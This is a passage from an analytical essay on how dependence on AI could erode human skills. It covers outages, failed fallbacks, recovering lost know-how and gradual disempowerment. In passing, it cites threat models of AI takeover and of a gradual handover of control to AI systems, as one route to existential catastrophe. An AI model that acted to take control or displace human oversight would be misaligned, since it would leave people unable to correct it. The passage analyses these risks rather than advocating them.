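| Repair needs the systems that failed | 10 days | 60 days | 30 days | 20 days |
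| The same, and nobody has the manual skill | 10 days | 60 days | Never | 50 days |

Manual operation is a fallback that keeps a function going when the AI that normally runs it fails. In an ordinary fault, engineers repair the AI long before anyone needs the fallback, so a city could lose the ability to run the function by hand and get through hundreds of such faults without noticing. The loss matters only when repair is slow, and in this example it then makes the shortage two and a half times as long.

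The formula assumes that people can do all of the work or none of it, but usually they could do some. Suppose that clerks with telephones and paper lists can deliver 60% of the usual food from the first day. The ten days of stock then have to cover only the missing 40%, so they last 25 days. After that, people would have to live on 60% of the usual supply until the repair was complete, which would mean strict rationing but probably not collapse. But some functions have almost no stock. Power companies store very little electricity compared with what a country uses in a day, so if the grid stops, the shortage begins at once.

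The jump in repair time from two days to sixty also needs an explanation. One possible explanation is that the repair system can be part of what fails, as in Forster's story. Engineers have already met small versions of this problem. On 4 October 2021, a faulty command during maintenance cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet. It also disabled the internal tools that engineers would have used to fix the fault, so some of them had to go to the data centres in person, and Facebook was offline for about six hours. Automation can also prolong an outage. OpenAI (2026) traced its disruption of 23 July to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. Service recovered after about three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then caused a second disruption that lasted about three more hours.

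In both cases, people who understood the systems restored them on the same day. A sixty-day failure would need a different kind of cause. A war or a severe solar storm might destroy chips or transformers that manufacturers take many months to replace. But these events would also stop power and transport directly, so much of the harm would happen even in a society that had never used AI. A cause more specific to AI would be the discovery that a widely used model had a dangerous hidden flaw. Governments might order everyone to stop using it even though the hardware still worked, and the ban could last as long as it took to build and test a replacement.

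### Whether people can take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why people who supervise machines tend to be badly prepared to take over from them. Designers automate whatever they can, then ask a human operator to watch for faults and handle whatever the machine can't. The operator gets little practice at running the process, but has to step in when it is behaving strangely and running it requires more skill than usual.

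Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that operators in manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in response to an alarm doesn't have that time to prepare.

Bainbridge's most important point for the fragility argument is that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and later operators would not have that skill. A fallback that works well in the first decade of automation may therefore fail in the third, even if the written procedure hasn't changed. In the formula, $M$ grows as experienced people retire. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise. Few organisations want to spend more on training for events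 that almost never happen.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied the accountants in Lenharo's article, who did lose their automation. The software had tracked fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, and calculated how much value they lost each year. While it was running, neither the accountants nor their managers had noticed the loss of skill, which supports the idea that a fallback can disappear without anyone noticing.

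But the case also shows why such a loss is usually survivable. The firm chose to withdraw the software, so the change was not an emergency. Work on asset records can wait days or weeks, which protects a firm as a large stock would. Accountants elsewhere still knew how to do the work, and the firm was able to rebuild its skills. The same loss would cause a collapse only if it occurred in a function that can't wait, at a time when nobody elsewhere could help.

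*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) generalises from this research. Organisations tend to assume that human ability will return once they remove an AI system, but Frimpong argues that they may lack skilled staff, practical know-how and confidence in their own judgement. This is plausible, but the paper's two main cases give little evidence for it. One is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, and Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has documented how it affected the company's recruiters afterwards. The other is a Dutch algorithm that helped officials wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of benefit fraud. Its aftermath is well documented, but consisted mainly of debt, broken families, delayed compensation and the fall of a government, rather than a loss of officials' ability to assess claims.

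Companies may also have a financial reason to stop maintaining the human skills they would need if AI failed. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how managers see an AI produce plausible work and conclude that it has replaced the skill behind the work. They hire fewer juniors, so fewer people learn the job from experienced colleagues, and the firm becomes more dependent on outside AI platforms. Output can stay high throughout, so the firm discovers the loss of skill only when something breaks in an unfamiliar way and few people understand the system well enough to fix it.

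Rohde's paper synthesizes other research and contains no new data on how often this happens. Some of its evidence has dated quickly, such as a 2025 trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then. Their improvement weakens Rohde's claim that firms are overestimating AI, but it strengthens the worry about fallbacks, because firms have less reason to keep people who can work without AI if the AI is good.

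### One fault in many places

If AI stopped working at a single water company, engineers from the next town could help. The fragility argument therefore depends on a correlated failure, in which several systems fail at once from the same cause.

The clearest example so far came on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its security program on Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Many could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to restart them one by one and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online ten days later.

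The fallbacks worked unevenly. Some airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand, and many British family doctors went back to paper, which were simple tasks that people still knew how to do. Delta Air Lines had a harder problem because its crews and aircraft were in the wrong places, and the software that matched them up could not process so many changes. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its dispatchers had presumably not forgotten how to assign a pilot to a plane, but there were too few of them to do it by hand for thousands of flights. Delta depended on the software even though its staff had not lost much skill, so better training alone would not have solved the problem.

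Shared causes matter so much because they undo the usual arithmetic of backups. Suppose that three AI services are each unavailable 0.5% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three are down at a given moment is

$$0.005^3 = 0.000000125$$

which works out at about four seconds a year. Now suppose that 5% of each service's downtime comes from a cause that stops all three together. They would then all be down for at least $0.005 \times 0.05 = 0.00025$ of the time, or about 2.2 hours a year. A small shared weakness makes a total outage roughly two thousand times as common, even though each service is exactly as reliable as before.

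### The outage of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, three of the largest AI services, had outages on the same day in September 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it was unusual for all three to go down at once. The table combines the companies' own reports, as relayed by Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

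| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Recovery | What the company reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude (Anthropic) | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 13:30 | Up to three and a half hours later | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | About 14:43 | Routing fixed at about 15:17, followed by more errors | A routing error |

None of these reports establishes a shared cause, but a link between the Claude and Grok outages is plausible. SpaceXAI apologised to "impacted compute partners" after the Memphis outage, and Anthropic rents computing power from it there. According to *Colossus 1*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centres, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the capacity of one of SpaceXAI's Memphis sites. The two outages began about seven minutes apart. If Grok failed once a week at a random time, it would have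 about a 1 in 700 chance of failing within seven minutes of a given Claude outage. This evidence is only suggestive, because outages are more likely at busy times and Anthropic has not named the provider of the infrastructure that failed.

The companies have published nothing that connects ChatGPT's problems to Memphis. Those problems began more than an hour later, and OpenAI attributed them to a routing error. According to CircleID, the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare had reported no major incidents at the time. Some users also had problems with Google's Gemini, but Google did not acknowledge any incident.

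The harm was modest. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), an article in a Slovenian computer magazine, remarked that the world had, surprisingly, not stopped, and that when Claude goes down, people have to write their own code again. People evidently still could, and the modest harm suggests that few vital functions relied on those services from minute to minute. But almost any stock would last longer than three hours, so we can't infer from the outage whether a society would cope for three weeks. Hospital staff may be able to postpone their paperwork until the afternoon, but the hospital may be in serious trouble if they have to postpone it for a month.

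Such disruptions seem to be getting more common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis by Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints about online services. Ookla counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median daily number of complaints. If two services passed that threshold on the same date, Ookla counted it twice. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, there were 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

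The increase is probably less alarming than it looks. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 bad days, and the other three services for only 12 between them. Hardly anyone was reporting problems with Claude in early 2025, and Ookla calculated the median over the whole period, so those quiet months lowered the threshold for counting Claude's later days as bad. Some of its 39 days may reflect that many more people were using it. Complaint counts are also a poor measure of how serious an outage is. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported that on 3 September Americans had filed over 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT and about 1,400 about Claude, although Claude's trouble had started earlier.

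Ookla's figures do help with the question of coincidence. In the first quarter of 2026, Claude had 39 bad days out of 90 and ChatGPT had two. If these fell independently, one would expect

$$90 \times \frac{39}{90} \times \frac{2}{90} \approx 0.9$$

days in the quarter on which both had trouble. A shared bad day for Claude and ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause. For customers who used one as a backup for the other, though, the cause made little difference that morning.

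### Crises that pile up

Many smaller harms could add up to a collapse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a very capable AI, with "accumulative" ones, in which harms gradually weaken a society until a trigger it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative case with a deliberately speculative picture of 2040, in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and declining trust make one another worse.

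In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) bases a related account on three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms; these harms will interact to make the total much worse than the sum of its parts; and the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. According to Bales, some harms reduce a society's capacity to deal with all the others. Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest and weaken governments. Repeated emergencies could exhaust the institutions that respond to them, as Covid left British hospitals with little capacity to spare. Rich people who can buy protection may see less reason to act, and disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

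This matters for the fragility argument because it explains how repair times might grow even if no single failure gets any bigger. Suppose one team of engineers handles every serious AI failure in a region, each repair takes 20 days, and stocks last 25 days. If there is a failure every 30 days, the team finishes each repair before the next failure. If there is one every 15 days, a queue forms. The second failure has to wait 5 days for the team, so its repair ends just as the stocks run out. The third waits 10 days and causes a 5-day shortage, and every later failure causes a longer one. Having fewer or less skilled engineers would cause similar delays.

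Bales aims to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is likely, and sets aside most of the ways AI might help, such as strengthening cyber defence or making governments more capable. The paper also gives little direct support to the idea that an AI failure could cause a collapse. Bales describes three routes to existential catastrophe, and AI keeps working in all of them: extreme concentration of power, a gradual handover of control to AI systems, and an AI takeover. Deskilling appears only as one reason people might struggle to regain control. Bales does mention in a footnote that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war, which is closer to the fragility argument.

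### Spare suppliers and faster repairs

People can make their dependence on AI less fragile by using several suppliers. A company that can switch from one supplier's model to another's will hardly notice most outages. Switching is harder for a whole society, because the remaining suppliers need enough spare capacity for everyone who switches.

Suppose that three suppliers each handle a third of all work and can each take on 10% more than their normal load. If one fails, the other two can absorb only a fifth of its work. To absorb all of it, each would need spare capacity equal to half its normal load. Keeping that much capacity idle would be very expensive, and suppliers would be tempted to sell it instead.

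Suppliers that look separate may also share infrastructure. Claude and Grok are competitors, but Anthropic uses SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, so a fire or power cut there could affect both. Suppliers can also rely on the same cloud company. Advanced Television mentions a failure at Amazon's cloud division in October 2025, which began with a fault in an automated system for managing internet addresses. According to Amazon, the automation could not repair the damage, so engineers had to intervene by hand. A customer with two AI suppliers that both relied on that part of Amazon's cloud would have had less protection than it seemed. A more robust arrangement would include different hardware in different places and a simple system that can do the essential work without a large AI model.

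AI optimists can also reply that AI will shorten repairs. If it can find in minutes a fault that would take an engineer a week to find, most shortages will never begin. This is a strong reply for most failures, but it doesn't apply when the failure has stopped the AI that does the repairs.

An example with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. In it, a vital function fails a hundred times, with ten days of stock each time. In a society without AI, engineers take 12 days to fix each failure, so there are a hundred 2-day shortages, or 200 days in total. In a society that depends on AI, machines fix 99 of the failures in 2 days each, and there is no shortage. The last failure also disables the AI, and nobody has the manual skill, so the repair takes 60 days and causes one 50-day shortage.

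The society with AI has a quarter as many total days without food deliveries. But many people would die in a single 50-day interruption, whereas they could survive a hundred two-day ones. Bales similarly argues that AI could make fewer errors than people and still do more harm, if its failures bring down whole systems instead of single parts. Whether AI makes a society more fragile therefore depends on how rare the worst failures are and whether anyone keeps a fallback for them. If people kept the skill to switch to manual operation in 30 days, the worst shortage in this example would last 20 days instead of 50. The model by Park and colleagues suggests that regular drills or brief interruptions could help them keep that skill.

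### Would a collapsed society recover?

Most writers on recovery from collapse are fairly optimistic. In *The Precipice*, Ord points out that people developed farming and cities independently in several parts of the world. Survivors of a modern collapse would start with advantages those people lacked, including books, tools, domesticated crops and the knowledge that an advanced civilisation is possible. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez (2020) considered several kinds of collapse, including one that kills 99.99% of the population, and judged it unlikely that any of them would lead directly to extinction. One reason is that survivors could live for a while on supplies the dead had left behind while they learned to grow their own food.

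$S$ can therefore increase dramatically after a disaster. A warehouse that would feed a city of a million for ten days would feed a thousand survivors for about 27 years if the food didn't spoil. Most of it would spoil, and gaining time through mass death is horrible, but the extra time makes extinction less likely.

Enfeeblement weakens this optimism because the usual scenarios assume that survivors would know roughly what people know today. If one person in ten thousand can run a water treatment plant by hand, a group of 800,000 survivors would include about 80 who can, and they could teach others. If nobody can, the survivors would have no teacher. Books would help if they were on paper or somebody could still power a computer, but practical skill is hard to write down. Bainbridge's operators, for example, needed to get a feel for the process before each shift.

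History offers some evidence of how long it takes to recover a lost skill. In the 1980s, the United States made a secret material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank. The government had kept few records of the process, and by the time it needed more Fogbank, around 2000, almost all the experts had retired or left. Even with the resources of a rich country and everything else in working order, engineers needed most of a decade and tens of millions of dollars to work out how to make it again.

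Greece after about 1200 BC is closer to a real collapse. Its palaces fell, and Linear B, a script that only a small number of palace scribes seem to have used, disappeared with them. Greeks did not write again for roughly four hundred years, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet. This supports the worry about specialists, because a society can lose a major skill when it loses the few people who have it. The Greeks could relearn writing from neighbours, but if every country depended on the same AI, there might be no neighbours who still had the lost skill.

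Even four hundred years would be a temporary loss, terrible for the people who lived through it but brief compared with the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have existed. Anyone who thinks people would probably rebuild a civilisation about as good as the old one should therefore call the collapse a global catastrophe, not an existential one. The rebuilding might fail for reasons unrelated to skill. For instance, earlier generations have burned much of the easily reached coal and oil, though survivors could salvage metal from the ruins.

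Forster's ending suggests that humanity will outlast the underground cities. Just before he and his mother die, one character tells her that he has seen people living on the surface, outside the Machine. Today, many millions of people similarly grow their own food on small farms with few machines. An AI failure could devastate the cities and leave many of these farmers alive, with skills that other survivors could learn. Lost skill could make a collapse permanent only if AI had replaced that kind of farming almost everywhere, and for so long that nobody remembered how to do it.

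## Could lost competence stop people correcting a mistake?

The lock-in argument is about a society whose AI never breaks down and keeps supplying food and electricity, but which is on course for a bad outcome. Perhaps the systems that run its economy optimize for a goal that somebody specified badly decades ago, or its doctors follow AI advice that slowly harms patients. People have eventually corrected many of their worst mistakes, but according to the lock-in argument, people who had lost their competence by relying on machines could no longer do so, and the mistake would become permanent.

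The argument is easiest to assess as a chain:

1. The society's course is wrong, or becomes wrong as circumstances change.
2. Someone notices.
3. Someone knows a better course.
4. Those people have the power to change it.
5. The society can bear the cost of changing.

Once a course is wrong, people can correct it only if the other four conditions all hold. For leaded petrol, those conditions eventually held. American companies began selling it in 1923, and some doctors warned about it almost at once. But the evidence that lead was building up in nearly everyone came largely from the geochemist Clair Patterson, who was measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth and kept finding contamination. He published a warning in 1965. Refiners knew other ways to stop engines knocking, governments could regulate fuel, and drivers could afford the change, so the United States began phasing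 out lead in the 1970s. If a machine had made Patterson's measurements and automatically subtracted the contamination, people might have taken much longer to ask where it came from.

Each kind of loss threatens a different part of the chain.

| What correction requires | What could prevent it |
| --- | --- |
| Noticing the mistake | Skill loss: nobody can check the AI's work |
| Knowing a better course | Skill loss: nobody can work out an alternative |
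| Having the power to change course | Disempowerment: nobody has to listen to those who object |
| Bearing the cost | Dependence: people cannot live without the systems they want to change |

A society can therefore be unable to correct a mistake even if its people have kept their skills. Engineers who understood exactly what was wrong would be no help if they had no influence, or if the only remedy they knew would starve the country.

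### How a delay becomes permanent

Let $c$ be the chance that people correct a mistake in a given year. It is the product of four chances, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

$$c = p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{know}} \times p_{\text{power}} \times p_{\text{cost}}$$

If each is 50%, then $c$ is about 6%, and the mistake has only a 4% chance of lasting fifty years. If skill loss cuts the chance of noticing from 50% to 5%, the mistake has a 73% chance of lasting fifty years, which would be a disaster for the people who live through it. But its chance of lasting a thousand years is still only about 0.2%. A lower chance of correction makes a mistake last longer, but if the chance stays above some fixed positive level, somebody will almost certainly correct the mistake eventually.

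If the chance of correction instead starts at the same 6% but falls by a tenth every year, as experts retire and dependence deepens, there is about a 53% chance that nobody ever corrects the mistake. The people in this example start out as competent as those in the first, but their competence keeps declining.

The lock-in argument thus depends on the long-run claim that nothing stops the decline before the chance of correction reaches zero. A few people who maintain a skill, or a generation that decides to relearn it, would be enough to stop the decline.

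### Who would notice?

People can notice some mistakes without expertise. They can tell that they are hungry without knowing anything about farming, or that they hate how they live without knowing how to code. Losing skills matters more when the harm is slow or hidden, or when people would have to know what they are missing to notice it.

Even skilled people may overlook such harm if AI writes the first draft. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that when engineers looking for hazards in machines such as care robots start from an AI's list, they tend to think in its categories and spend most of their time checking what is on it instead of looking for what is missing. If they find something new, they doubt themselves because the AI didn't mention it. Their managers, who have seen a draft appear in minutes, also give them less time.

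In Siddique's model, these four effects multiply. As an invented example, suppose the AI finds 80% of hazards and an engineer working alone would find 70%. If each effect cuts the engineer's detection rate by a fifth, the engineer finds only 29% of the hazards the AI missed, and together they overlook about 14% of all hazards. If they work separately and compare lists afterwards, only the time pressure remains, and they overlook about 9%.

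The model is theoretical, and Siddique estimated rather than measured that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their time on checking. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. AI can now do many more tasks, so people would run into this problem less often, though perhaps with less practice at recognising it.

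Skilled people can easily break the bad working habit of starting from an AI's analysis by doing their own first. The habit becomes much harder to break once they can no longer do the analysis themselves.

Software developers may be closest to that point. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the engineers who had used AI fell furthest behind the others on debugging questions. Even engineers who keep that skill may have too much code to check. Suppose AI lets an engineer produce forty times as much code in a day as they could write by hand, and they read code ten times as fast as they write it. Reading one day's output would then take four days.

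People can also keep influencing work they no longer understand. An engineer can direct an AI by asking for a feature, trying it and asking for a correction, without learning how the code works. How often people step in would therefore be a poor measure of whether any of them could spot a hidden fault.

### AI can notice mistakes too

AI may now notice mistakes that people can't, a possibility the lock-in argument often overlooks. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in more of their procedures when they had AI. In one of the working methods that Siddique analyses, engineers list the hazards they can think of, then ask an AI what they have missed. Siddique cites a study by Diemert and Weber in which 64% of language models' answers about hazards contained useful information. Newer models would probably do better.

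Even experts who have lost none of their skill miss mistakes. Siddique points out that some faults in a machine's design are discovered only through accidents, often years later. A society could therefore lose much of its human skill and still get better at catching errors, provided that AI systems report the errors they find and people act on those reports.

People can most easily check an AI's verdict in mathematics. A small, simple program can check every step of a formal proof, so mathematicians need only trust that program and understand what the theorem states. Nobody has a program that checks whether a country is on the right course. Siddique makes a similar point about safety engineering, where five experienced engineers will analyse the same machine in five different ways and have no authoritative answer to compare them with. AI systems trained on similar data may also make the same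 mistakes, in which case asking several of them would add little.

If two AI systems disagreed, people without expertise would need some way to choose between them. People already do this when two doctors disagree, by comparing track records and checking what rival experts say. This can work well without medical knowledge, but it requires advisers who are independent of each other and outcomes that people can eventually see. It would fail most easily for mistakes about values. For example, if an economy produced more every year but left people lonelier, an AI trained to value output might not treat that as a mistake.

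### Can people recover what they have forgotten?

Part of the knowledge behind a written recipe can be lost even when the recipe survives, as happened with Fogbank, a secret warhead material that American engineers had to learn to make again. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, decided in 2000 to restart production so that it could refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported in March 2009 that the NNSA had foreseen the risk and planned to open a new plant early, practise in a small surviving pilot plant, and develop an easier substitute in case Fogbank proved too difficult.

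It did none of these things fully. Managers dropped the substitute because they had made Fogbank before and were confident they could do so again. They stopped paying for the pilot plant in 2003 to fund other programmes and resumed only in 2004. The new plant opened about a year late. In March 2007, the NNSA discovered problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

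According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which is based on an article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal, engineers reconstructed the process from historical records and produced purer Fogbank than the original. But an impurity in the original turned out to be essential to how the material worked, so they had to change the process to bring it back.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the NNSA's statement that it never lost the recipe and only had to rebuild the capacity to produce FOGBANK, though the departure of experienced staff had made this harder. This can be reconciled with GAO's account. The agency may well have had the recipe, but if its records had explained why the impurity mattered, presumably nobody would have removed it.

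The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited. This was about 2% of the estimated cost of refurbishing the W76. GAO also noted that the delay in opening the new plant almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead, so slow construction may have mattered as much as lost knowledge. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, written by critics of new warheads, concludes that the NNSA only needed to give the work some emphasis. That seems to understate the difficulty of a job that took eight years, but it is right that the loss was reversible.

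The engineers could tell when a batch was wrong because they had a specification and old warheads for comparison. A deskilled society might lack that ability. People who had forgotten what a good result looks like could follow an old recipe and never discover that they had failed.

The US Navy restored a simpler skill, celestial navigation, at much lower cost. Navigators use a sextant to measure the angles of the sun and stars, then work out the ship's position from them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015), the academy taught the skill for more than a century before cutting the required course in 1998, and the Navy ended all training in the fleet in 2006. The Navy began teaching ships' navigators again in 2011, mainly because it feared cyberattacks on electronic navigation. In *Charting a New Course*, the Navy's own account,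 Arneson (2015) says the academy removed the subject in 2006 and resumed teaching it in the summer of 2015. The sources may differ on when the academy stopped because some instruction continued after the required course ended.

Recovery was easy because others still had the skill. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors shared materials with the Naval Academy, which still had its sextants. Arneson adds that there was a standard textbook and that the order came from the head of the Navy, so no one had to persuade a reluctant department. Not every group with the skill lasted as long. The Los Angeles Times also mentions a private foundation that once had more than 500 celestial navigators but disbanded in 2002 because, according to its founder, the old navigators had all died.

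The Navy gave up little to get this fallback. Neither account includes the cost, but the academy fitted the training into three hours of an existing course. Three hours is enough to teach the principles, but probably not how to get a reliable position from a rolling deck. Even a skilled navigator may be off by a mile and a half. More encouragingly, the Navy acted before anything had gone wrong.

### A loss with no neighbours to help

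Both of these recoveries took place in a country full of other experts. Tasmania may show what happens without them. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia around the end of the last ice age. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that Tasmanians lost a series of valuable skills over the next 8,000 years or so, until Europeans arrived. The probable losses include bone tools, nets, fishing spears and cold-weather clothing.

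Henrich's explanation doesn't require anybody to have become less intelligent. Learners try to copy the most skilled person they know, and most of them do slightly worse. Occasionally someone does better, through luck or insight, and becomes the model for the next generation. A larger population produces more of these lucky improvements. The average level of skill $\bar{z}$ then changes in each generation by

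$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

where $N$ is the number of learners, $\alpha$ is how far a typical copy falls short of the model, and $\beta$ is how much the copies vary. Complex skills are harder to copy, so they have a larger $\alpha$. A skill holds steady when the population equals

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

and declines in any smaller population. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 7, about 620 people are enough to maintain the skill. If it is 9, maintaining the skill takes about 4,600. An isolated population of 4,000 would therefore keep the simpler skill and gradually lose the more complex one. *Demography*, a textbook chapter on the model, emphasises that the same process of learning produces both results.

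The equation applies to AI if $N$ is the number of people who practise a skill without it. If only 600 people in the world still did some difficult kind of diagnosis unaided, the model predicts that their average skill would decline from one generation to the next, even if all 600 were dedicated to it. Henrich (2006) later clarified that "skill" in the model includes knowledge as well as dexterity, so the model can cover diagnosis. But if enough people take up the skill again, the average begins to rise, so the model does not support the idea that such a loss is permanent. Books and recordings should also help, because they preserve the best performance for people to copy.

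Critics doubt that Henrich's model explains what happened in Tasmania. According to a review of the archaeology cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. This is nearly the opposite of what the model predicts, though the two sides disagree about the clothes. In the paper's experiment, successive groups of people made paper planes. The planes flew further over time when each person learned from one predecessor, but not when they learned from two or four, possibly because they had too much to take in.

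*Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions further objections: some small populations maintain very complex technologies, and population size matters less under more realistic assumptions. But Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found that Henrich's model largely held up under more conservative assumptions. The mathematics therefore seems more robust than the historical example. Tasmanians may also have stopped making some tools because they no longer needed them. Either way, they lived on the island for thousands of years without those skills, and it was British colonisation that devastated them.

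If AI caused the same loss everywhere, the whole world would be in Tasmania's position, except that it would still have the AI. This is an important difference from the fragility argument, in which the AI fails and people lose their best teacher along with everything else. In a lock-in the AI still works, so people who wanted to relearn medicine or engineering could ask it to teach them. They would need a reason to do so and, as the Turkish school trial suggests, a tutor that withheld solutions. Relearning this way may still fail in the most important case, where the mistake lies in the AI's own judgement, because the AI may teach the mistake as well.

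### Losing the power to change course

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people might lose power without anybody taking it from them. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this need explains much of why the systems serve people, and that it is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

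For more than a century, about 60% of national income in the United States has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler can't antagonise the army too badly, and a police officer can refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that live on AI revenue to behave the same way. They apply similar reasoning to culture. An ideology that ruins its followers has tended to die out with them, but it could survive indefinitely if AI systems spread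 it instead of people.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may be richer than they are today, but their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, who in some ways have more means than ever to express their cultures but have little say in the states they live in. In the absolute version, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. A booming economy would make the relative version harder to notice, but the researchers still regard it as an enormous loss of human potential.

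The obvious remedies may move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it replaces lost wages, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Power and skill also affect each other. If people expect AI to take over a profession, they stop training for it, which contributes to the loss of skill.

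The argument assumes that institutions serve people mainly because they need those people, though it does not require an AI to want power or a group to seize it. There are counterexamples to that assumption. Retired people supply little labour, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and governments protect their pensions. Norway became rich from oil and remained one of the most democratic countries, probably because its democracy was well established before it found the oil. A defender could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and that Norway still taxes its citizens and needs their work. The argument has not been tested directly, because every country still needs many people's labour.

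### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues say little about how harm can provoke people to fight back, and how their opposition can limit the harm. He makes the same objection to Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms. Both accounts describe feedback that makes things worse, as when companies use their profits to win weaker regulation and then make larger profits.

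Workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. People who feel that someone is taking away a freedom often try hard to get it back, which Jedlička gives as a psychological reason to expect more opposition. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

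Jedlička also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds. This could help prevent lock-in, because a region that adopted AI slowly could preserve skills for the others, much as the Merchant Marine Academy did for the Navy.

The paper's title refers to the possibility that people react to advanced AI before it arrives. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which the expectation of a technological upheaval changes society enough to redirect the technology. Predicting disempowerment could then help to prevent it.

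Kulveit and colleagues do discuss whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that the pressures on each system spill over into the others, and that governments with AI could predict and shut down unrest. Jedlička finds this discussion too brief, which is partly fair, but the historical cases don't settle the matter in Jedlička's favour. The Luddites noticed what was happening and objected fiercely, but the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the machines stayed in use. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

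The disagreement may be largely about timing. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which employers no longer do. Resistance would therefore have its best chance early, while people still had something to withhold, and the outcome would depend on whether the harm became obvious before they lost that leverage. Jedlička does not predict whether it would. Jedlička argues that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely, which does not rule out a violent one, and accepts that failed uprisings could entrench the existing order, that people whose livelihoods depend on AI may organise to defend it, and that humanity could still lose control permanently.

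### When switching off would amount to suicide

People who noticed a mistake, knew a better course and had the power to choose it might still find that the change required too great a sacrifice. The best-known version of this worry comes from *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a *Wired* article by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The article quotes a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which Joy had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and injured one of Joy's friends. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

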